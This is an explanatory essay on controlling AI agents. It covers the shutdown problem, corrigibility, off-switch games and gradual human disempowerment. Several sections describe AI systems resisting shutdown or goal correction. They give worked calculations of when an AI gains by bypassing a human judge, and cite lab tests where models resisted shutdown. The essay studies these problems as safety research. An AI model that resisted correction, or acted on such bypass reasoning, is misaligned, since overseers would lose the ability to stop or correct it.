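Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a week, and two of them cause serious damage. A strict rule prevents 90% of that damage but also blocks 200 harmless tasks, which staff then do by hand. If staff make a serious mistake in 1% of those tasks, they cause two incidents, and the weekly total rises from 2 to 2.2. If they make one in only 0.1% of those tasks, the total falls to 0.4, and the rule is worth having if the company can spare the labour. Limits are also more useful when an agent's worst mistakes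 are much larger than a person's, such as when a clerk might delete one file but an agent could delete a whole system before anyone noticed.

A milder limit is to make the agent ask for permission, which Amazon says Kiro does by default. But an engineer who receives 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the requests will slow the agent down and provide very little protection.

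Closer control of an agent's steps can also reduce control of the result, a tension Di Nucci describes in *The Control Paradox* (2020). An airline passenger doesn't control the aircraft but can count on reaching another continent by the evening. If he insisted on flying it himself, he would control every movement but could no longer count on arriving. Similarly, a manager who approves each step of an agent's work may get the result too late for it to be useful.

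Training can give a developer some control over what a model writes but make the model's shortcuts harder to see, as happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

Delegation increases people's control over the result only if whoever receives the task is reliable. The passenger's trust is reasonable because pilots need licences, mechanics inspect the aircraft, and investigators study every crash. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, AI agents have no comparable safeguards yet. Their reliability is in doubt, so the passenger's example does not show that people should simply delegate more to them.

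Some limits reduce an agent's usefulness much less than others. Most useful work doesn't require an agent to delete a live system, transfer a large sum or publish an attack on a stranger, so a company can block such steps or send them to a person for review. Agents can do reversible work more freely, with people or software checking the records afterwards. Anthropic uses both barriers that stop some actions in advance and monitoring that finds others later.

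This division works badly when an action is both urgent and hard to undo. An agent that defends a hospital's network may have to disconnect a server within seconds of an attack, and a patient's monitor may depend on that server. Waiting for approval may let the attack spread, but acting without it may shut off the monitor. The hospital can decide in advance which machines the agent must never disconnect, but an attacker who gets into one of those machines can use it for longer.

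## Stopping, correcting and replacing an AI system

A hospital that dares not disconnect a server because a patient's monitor depends on it has an off switch it can hardly use. To recover from an AI system's mistakes, people need several abilities that are easy to confuse:

- **Interruptibility:** people can stop the system.
- **Corrigibility:** the system does not resist when people correct it, change its goals or shut it down.
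- **Reversibility:** people can undo what the system has done.
- **Replaceability:** its users can manage without it, using other software or their own staff.

Suppose an AI system plans a hospital's operating theatres, beds and shifts. A manager can stop it at once, so it is interruptible. It does nothing to prevent this, and it follows new priorities when she sets them, so it is also corrigible. Its effects are only partly reversible. Staff can restore yesterday's timetable from a copy, but they can't give back the three weeks a patient lost when the system postponed her operation. The system is not replaceable, because the people who used to plan the timetable have left, and surgeons wouldn't know which theatre to go to if the manager switched it off.

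None of these abilities guarantees another. A trading program is interruptible but not corrigible if it blocks every attempt to change its settings but the bank can still cut its power. An email assistant may stop on command, but nobody can unsend the messages it has already sent. People can also be unable to stop a program they could easily do without, such as the poetry program running on thousands of strangers' computers.

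Writers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in its companion report on agents, uses "interruptibility" for people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. This covers much of corrigibility and reversibility, but people could still be unable to do without a system that is fully interruptible in this sense.

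### Why a system might resist shutdown

An AI system can resist shutdown without fearing death. If it always does what it expects to serve its goal best, it has a reason to stay switched on. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from this point, as does Bostrom's paper-clip example.

It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal. Suppose the hospital's system aims to fill as many theatre slots as possible, and its programmers want it to treat the sickest patients first instead. That change would leave some slots empty, which is worse by the system's current goal, so the system has a reason to prevent the change even if it correctly works out that its programmers always meant it to put the sickest first.

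Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent must tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or shut it down, and must not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. They argue that penalties for bad behaviour are not enough, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers still has a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover.

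Programmers could instead reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from continuing to run. If shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 20, it gains by getting them to press it, and might behave dangerously to make that happen. An approach called utility indifference sets the reward equal to the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

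Soares and colleagues show that this has strange results. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, so the agent would receive 10 in compensation after tails as well. Building the arm raises the agent's expected value from 5 to 10 but achieves nothing. Such an agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown whenever it is unlucky. It also would not give up any expected value, however little, to make sure that machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

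Even the stop command is hard to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machinery at once may endanger people nearby. But if the agent has to dismantle its work first, parts of it may need to keep running for days.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting a few conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, which is a problem because long projects require patience.

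Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments show that AI systems would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and staying switched on may serve one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A request to shut down also changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI system that gives weight to people's wishes might keep working only until somebody asks it to stop.

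This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a system will resist shutdown just because it pursues a goal. But people most need an off switch when training has given a system the wrong goals, and then they can't assume that it gives much weight to their wishes. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. When the UN (2026) announced its scientific panel's preliminary report, it quoted Yoshua Bengio on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". Thorstad accepts that resistance occurs in some situations but considers the tests too limited to predict what would happen in a catastrophe.

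### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI system that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The system aims to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but the AI does not.

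| AI's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose an AI is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a value of −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI defers to a person who judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI does better by deferring because her decision reflects information it lacks.

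If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the AI does better by bypassing her.

In this example, the break-even point equals the AI's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. If it were 90% sure that the action was good, it would do better to bypass anyone who was wrong more than 10% of the time. If it were completely sure, acting would be worth 10 and deferring 10 × (1 − *e*). Deferring could then never be better, and would be worse if she had any chance of making a mistake. The calculation is the same if the AI is certain but wrong, which is when people would most want to stop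 it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they model human error more realistically, with mistakes less likely when more is at stake. They don't think an AI system should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that gave it a stronger reason to defer to people but made it less useful to them, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would not know which actions to propose.

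### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the AI already aims at what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had given an example of what could go wrong. Suppose programmers tell an AI system to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and may study people's reactions to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is unsure which drug is best, not whether to use drugs.

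In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might fail to learn what people prefer. In the game, the person's decision is also the AI's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the AI might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

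The game also has no penalty for asking. In the example, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting at once, so the AI would stop deferring if the penalty for the delay were more than 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) considers the related problem of when to use limited human oversight.

The person may also know less than the AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows which version its code works on, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

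| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. The AI therefore has a reason to sometimes act without asking the user, even though they share a goal and she reasons perfectly.

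If the AI could tell her which version its code works on, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Full communication removes the problem, but Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make the AI defer less. Giving the user more information of her own can also have this effect. Designers can't assume that every improvement in communication will make an AI more likely to accept correction.

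### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control over shutdown by how a system behaves, which people can test more easily than its intentions. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request. They set three conditions:

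- **Obedience:** the system, along with any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system continue would be worse for her.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of well-being.

They call a system that is obedient, cautious and keeps the person vigilant "shutdown instructable", and prove that on average it does her no net harm. Without the caution requirement, a system could obey every request and keep people fully informed, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person has no reason to request a shutdown that would hurt her more than leaving the system on. The hospital's scheduling system fails the caution requirement, although nobody designed it to, because it worked so well that the hospital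 let its planners go.

Carey and Everitt compare this standard with two weaker ones. A "shutdown-aligned" system stops whenever it ought to, with or without an instruction. This suits a system that nobody can watch constantly, but a shutdown-aligned system may disobey a person who wants it to follow orders. A "non-obstructive" system would leave a person at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if her wishes changed and she changed her instructions to match. They prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. Non-obstruction does not require caution, so the hospital's system could pass because almost any timetable is better than none.

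None of the earlier methods Carey and Everitt examined guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions. Their own method guarantees it whenever it is achievable, but the system has to know when shutdown would be good for the person. A system that knew her values that completely would need her instructions much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

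Later papers propose other approaches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of goals that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for making any goal compatible with shutdown. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes systems that aim to be shut down, and argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down.

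Developers could also train agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Thorstad describes an experiment in which such agents collected coins in simple grid games. They learned to collect nearly as many as possible in whatever time they had, but were about as likely to let a game end early as to press a button that extended it. Thorstad calls the coins they missed by ending early a safety tax, and shows that it can be arbitrarily large because the agents pass up extra time no matter how much they could do with it. The tax would be small for a hospital scheduler, which gains little by prolonging its own operation, but could be large for an agent managing a ten-year research project. Coin games are also weak evidence of how agents that work with people and software would behave.

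### How dependence makes a system hard to give up

Lock-in can make even a perfectly corrigible AI system hard to give up, partly because switching is expensive. To change suppliers, a hospital would have to move its records, connect the new system to its pharmacy and payroll, and retrain its staff. If this costs £2 million, the current supplier can overcharge the hospital by almost that much in total before switching would save the hospital money.

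The cost of losing staff is harder to estimate. Klarna could recruit customer-service agents again fairly quickly, but a hospital's planners may have known things that nobody wrote down, such as which surgeons always run late.

Switching off an AI system may achieve little if the system has already passed its work to other agents, as Carey and Everitt note. Developers also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, after publishing them, because anyone may have kept a copy. According to the Singapore Consensus, people can also remove such a model's safeguards relatively easily. But published weights protect users from being locked in to a supplier, because no supplier can take the model away or change it without their consent.

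Even when an off switch works, the more people depend on an AI system, the more confident they need to be that it is faulty before they switch it off. Suppose the manager suspects that the scheduling system has a fault that would harm ten patients today. Switching it off would harm five, because the hospital would have to cancel operations. To minimize expected harm, she should switch it off only if she thinks the fault is more than 50% likely. If spare planners could reduce the harm from a shutdown to one patient, that threshold would fall to 10%.

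### What would make shutdown practical?

The Singapore Consensus recommends several measures for AI agents, based on research, official guidance and developers' own accounts. It describes its findings as exploratory and says the evidence varies considerably in maturity. Expert agreement is some reason to adopt a measure, but it doesn't show how much harm the measure prevents.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. The hospital's system might be allowed to read staff absences but not medical records, and to propose cancelling an operation but not to cancel it. The Singapore Consensus calls this one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, and authorities in Singapore, the United States and China give similar advice. The main drawback is the extra work, because somebody has to decide what each task requires and approve exceptions. Huawei's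 cloud service warns customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

**Tested shutdown** requires a stop mechanism that works independently of the agent. The mechanism can act in stages. A framework from IBM first slows an agent down, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Regular drills would show whether the mechanism works and what else stops with it. The hospital might discover that its pharmacy orders depend on the timetable. A drill on a quiet Sunday causes little disruption, but it doesn't show much about what a shutdown would do on a busy Monday.

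The organisations involved also have to agree who does what. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to build the mechanism, the organisation using the agent to decide when to intervene, and whoever controls the agent's environment to reverse the agent's effects where necessary. An external switch is well suited to ordinary faults, but Soares and colleagues warn against relying on barriers around a system that has reasons to get past them, because a system smarter than its makers might succeed.

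**Backups** let people return a system to an earlier state, but restoring one also discards the good work done since. If the hospital's system makes 40 changes an hour, restoring an hour-old copy loses at most 40. If staff find the fault after three days, restoring the last sound copy would discard 2,880 changes, most of them probably correct. A log that lets staff undo one group of related actions would be better for faults they discover late, and Google Cloud recommends grouping actions this way. Logs and copies take storage and staff time, and neither can reverse effects outside the computer.

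**Fallback staff** are probably the most expensive measure. Four planners at £50,000 each would cost the hospital £200,000 a year. Assuming a long outage would cost £5 million and they could prevent all of that loss, they would be worth employing if such outages happened more than once every 25 years. They would also need to plan some real timetables by hand to stay in practice, and those timetables might be worse than the system's. The case for employing them depends mostly on such estimates and on the limited evidence that people lose skills they don't use. A second AI supplier might be cheaper, but could fail at the same time if both suppliers used the same model or data centre.

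**Staged delegation** means giving an AI system more authority only as it proves reliable. The hospital could first compare the system's timetables with the planners' own, then let it propose changes, then let it make routine changes without approval. The Singapore Consensus recommends phased introduction, with conditions for expanding or restricting an agent's autonomy. The hospital should set those conditions in advance, because managers who have come to depend on a system will be tempted to explain away poor results. For example, the hospital could decide to take back a task if cancellations rise above a fixed rate.

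This takes time, especially when the errors that matter are rare. As a rule of thumb, after *n* decisions without a serious error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 changes, the hospital would need about 30,000 changes without one. At 100 routine changes a day, that would take 300 days.

Even then, the record covers only the kinds of decision the system has made so far. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle a flu epidemic, or how it would behave with more authority. The hospital can take a task back only if somebody can still do it, so it should not let its planners go as soon as the system passes the last stage.

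## Gradual loss of human influence over society

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which sensible individual decisions to hand work to AI can together make it hard for people to take that work back, across a society's economy, culture and government. For example, a hospital that replaces its planners with AI can hire new ones as long as other hospitals still employ some. If every hospital does the same, there may be nobody left to hire.

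### How humanity can have goals without anyone in charge

Humanity may have control to lose even though nobody is in charge of it. Chin and colleagues accept that it has no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, but they argue that its goals emerge from what billions of people say, buy, imitate and believe, and that bodies such as the United Nations sometimes put these goals into words.

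Humanity's control loop worked in the phase-out of CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Its first version would only have halved CFC production, but they soon tightened it into a ban, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

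The loop also corrected a later failure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

People carried out every step, as chemists, diplomats, factory managers and inspectors. AI systems might do many of these jobs better. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that if AI systems took over these jobs, the results would depend less and less on what people want.

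### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) set out this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to seize power, and it has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI will remove much of that need.
3. Votes and consumer choice cannot fully replace it.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another.
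5. The result may be irreversible.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

A government that depends on wage taxes has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects citizens as much as laws do.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, compares a government funded by AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from natural resources and needs less from its citizens. Countries that depend on oil are the nearest real test of how such funding might affect democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries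 over a much longer period and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is, while several Gulf monarchies provide generous public services but allow little political opposition.

A state can look after people whose labour it hardly needs, as some oil states do, but this doesn't guarantee them a say in how it is run. The example of oil states may also make the danger from AI look smaller than it is, because they still need people to staff the army, the police and the ministries, while a state with capable enough AI might not.

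### Will AI remove the need for human work?

People could lose influence before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and later with AI agents working alone. Competition will favour these teams if they get more done, even if their work poorly reflects their members' values. For example, a newspaper might still employ forty journalists while AI drafts determine most of what its readers learn.

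*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a narrower question, which is when an economy would stop relying on workers' savings to finance investment. In the model, the value at time *t* of reducing this reliance is

μ(*t*) = ∫ e^(−*r*(*s*−*t*)) [cost of reliance − workers' savings] d*s*

The integral runs from *t* into the indefinite future, *r* is the interest rate, and the cost is that of relying slightly more on workers. Reliance on workers falls when μ is positive and otherwise stays the same.

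Reliance on workers can therefore start to fall while their savings are still useful. Suppose that relying on workers brings a net benefit of 1 unit a year for ten years, then a net cost of 3 units a year forever because AI has improved. At 5% interest, the benefits are worth about 8 units today and the later losses about 36, so it already makes economic sense to start reducing reliance. These equations show how an economy could stop needing workers' money, but they don't show that any real economy is close to doing so.

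People may also remain necessary for longer than such models suggest. When machines can do most steps of a job cheaply, the steps that still need a person limit how much gets done, and the people who can do them become more valuable. This helps people only while such steps exist and many people can do them. If a hospital needs only one surgeon to approve what a hundred AI systems propose, that surgeon has power her former colleagues lack.

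### Votes, purchases and shares

People may still have votes, money and shares when their work is no longer needed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that these would be enough to keep at least some people in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Human customers would also decide which books, films and news make money, even if AI produced them all.

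The notes acknowledge that only a small fraction of people might own most of this capital. Humanity would then still be in control in one sense, but most people would have lost much of the control they had over their own lives. A right to shares or a pension also depends on a state to enforce it. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on a pension cannot earn more if the payments stop.

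Formal rights can also outlast the power that used to go with them. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how it spends them. However, British kings lost their power partly through open conflict. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was later beheaded, and James II fled during a revolution. The example therefore gives little reason to think that people would lose such power unnoticed or without a fight.

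Consumer choice has a different weakness, because culture shapes what consumers want. In experiments, social media feeds and chatbots have already slightly changed people's political views. The notes counter that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, so others will copy those who flourish. This is plausible for an addiction that makes someone lose their job, but less so for a belief that makes someone successful now and leaves their grandchildren without influence.

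Votes have the most direct effect, since they can remove a government. But an election changes who governs only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result. If AI systems do those jobs, whether the result takes effect depends largely on whose instructions they follow.

### Would AI loyal to its users protect them?

Many researchers would say that alignment is the solution to this gradual loss of influence. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. The paper estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that refusing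 to hand decisions to a wiser, aligned system could be a "grave mistake".

This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would lose influence, but it should reassure most people much less, because an AI system can serve someone else's interests instead of theirs. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose operator has told it to favour certain sellers. A customer asks for an item within her budget and gets one, but the agent has not shown her a cheaper one, and she doesn't notice anything wrong. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty, but the law is less clear about software.

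Government poses the same problem. AI systems loyal to a ministry may protect its budget and routines against the public and even the minister. AI systems loyal to the president personally would give the president far more power than presidents have now, because no official could refuse an order. Neither arrangement gives citizens an AI system that represents them.

People can lose control of software without noticing, even when it serves them well. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied earlier software that acted for its users, including spam filters. The filters made inboxes much better, but people's organised ability to challenge the rules for blocking email collapsed. A survey of users' satisfaction with their email would have missed this change. Software kept serving its users' interests for longer where independent institutions kept formal ways to object.

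The notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper also include an attempt to make the best case for its conclusion. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies develop models, and hundreds of firms sell products based on them. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so most sellers provide those. A minority pays for truthful advice, but these people use AI more cautiously and their share of the economy shrinks. No AI system in the scenario plots to take over. The notes describe the scenario as more convincing than expected, but less worrying than AI that seeks power.

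### Do losses reinforce one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it in others too. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying. A government that depends on the company's taxes may relax the rules, and AI-written media may make the change seem normal. The company then replaces more staff with AI.

The strength of the links determines whether the total loss of influence levels off or keeps growing. Suppose each loss eventually causes another one *g* times as large. If *g* is 0.5, an initial loss of 1 unit leads to a total loss of 2, because each later loss is half the size of the one before. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else stops them. Nobody has measured *g* for a real society, and it would change as people reacted.

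*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) focuses on people's reactions. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and others with similar accounts, describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

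Jedlička also expects human influence to change differently across countries rather than decline uniformly worldwide. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese government can restrict both AI and public discussion of it. Predictions of disempowerment could also prevent it if enough people believe them and act. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any great technical breakthrough.

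This makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less plausible. But resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so if AI removes that need, past strikes become a poor guide to future ones. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted security forces to make revolt harder.

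Jedlička makes no firm prediction. He allows that the gradual loss of influence could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power. His critique gives good reason to expect conflict, but much less to expect that ordinary people would win.

### Could people win their influence back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. The paper scores people's influence from 0 (none) to 1 (a strong say in what happens). A score of 0.1 in some future year would describe only that year, and people might later recover their influence, as many countries have recovered from dictatorship.

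A slow process also gives people more time than a sudden takeover does. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. The paper therefore suggests leaving most of the work until then.

That advice is risky if the means of recovery disappear early. People who overthrew dictators often relied on strikes or on soldiers who changed sides, and both depend on rulers needing people. Gamba and colleagues found that when closed systems absorbed the ways to challenge them, the loss was hard to reverse. They see similar decisions being made now about AI agents, as an industry-run foundation sets technical standards for what agents can do. People can still challenge these decisions. The claim that the loss would be irreversible is inferred from how power has worked so far, without direct evidence,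 and is the least certain of the five premises.

### Competitive pressure

People may hand over decisions even when they can see the danger. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or leave those decisions to faster AI systems. The table gives one company's gain, in invented units.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
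| **Company keeps people in charge** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company hands over to AI** | 5 | 1 |

The company gains more by handing over, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so they both hand over and each get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

AI companies seem to feel this pressure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, the company described how it was using AI to speed up its research. These positions can be consistent, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff without making anyone safer.

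Companies that face this choice repeatedly can do better than the table suggests. If each promises to cooperate until the other breaks the agreement, a company that breaks it gains 2 units now (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round. With these numbers, keeping the agreement is the better choice if each round is at least 50% likely to be followed by another. Cheating is also easier to notice when there are only a few leading companies. But if a company believes that winning the race would give it a permanent lead, it has little reason to fear its rivals' response in the next round.

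Chin and colleagues warn that talk of a race, especially from firms that sell the technology, may also exaggerate the pressure. A general who buys AI weapons because he wrongly believes that his opponent has them may cause the opponent to buy them too.

Laws can allow companies to keep people involved in decisions without losing business to competitors that don't. If every bank must let a person decide whether to repossess a home, no bank loses customers to a rival for doing so. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that law will become a key way to keep people involved in important decisions under competitive pressure. A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors, which is one reason for international treaties.

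### AI that develops AI

Handing AI research over to AI systems is a special case because it produces the next AI system. People who no longer understand how a company's software works can still hope that a better model will explain it to them, but they have less reason to trust the explanation if they also no longer understand how that model was made.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

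Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. This doesn't mean that research had become three or four times as fast, because people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, and the company was also using more computing power.

The work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days and agents can do 46 of them instantly. The project then takes 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. If agents could do 90 of the days, it would finish ten times as fast, and if they could do 99, a hundred times. Speed therefore rises slowly at first and then very quickly as agents take over the last human tasks. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, so it can't be used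 directly in this calculation.

The last tasks left to humans may include the checks that keep people in control. A company whose rival has automated its reviews will be tempted to do the same. A model's mistakes can also carry over to its successor. If the model helps choose the successor's training data and write its tests, the same blind spot may affect both, and the tests would then miss the resulting flaws.

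AI could also speed up alignment research. The notes on gradual disempowerment suggest that fairly well-aligned systems would help build better-aligned ones, so mild misalignment might not last. This depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good.

### When everyone depends on the same models

A model's mistakes matter more when many organisations use it. Suppose ten firms each have an AI outage on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, all ten fail on the same day with probability 0.01 to the tenth power, or once in a hundred billion billion days. If they all rely on one supplier with the same outage rate, all ten fail together on 1% of days, or between three and four days a year.

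Each firm has the same number of bad days whether the firms fail together or independently, so none of them has much reason to care about the difference. Society does, because a patient can go to another hospital only if that hospital is working. Independent failures are spread over more days, with at least one firm failing on about 9.6% of them, but the other firms are usually still working.

Most of the benefit comes from the second supplier. Two independent suppliers that each fail on 1% of days fail together on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. But if both use the same cloud provider, and it fails on 0.2% of days, they fail together at least 20 times as often.

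Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The evidence about AI is weaker. Chin and colleagues mention several failures of Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company made its coding agent Kiro mandatory for most engineers. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

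The market is concentrated. In late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the enterprise market for access to language models through programming interfaces. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, one of the three companies. It leaves out firms that run freely available models on their own computers, and it gives little indication of how easily customers could switch.

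Different suppliers' models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

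Relying on the same judgement can do harm even when nothing breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model employers choosing between applicants. An algorithm may be more accurate than each employer's own judgement, so every employer gains by adopting it. But once they all use it, an applicant it wrongly ranks low gets no second opinion, and the employers as a group can end up with worse staff than before. People's judgements also overlap, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. AI makes the problem worse only if models agree with each other more than the people they replace did, which researchers would have to measure for each job.

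### Measures of influence and slow decisions

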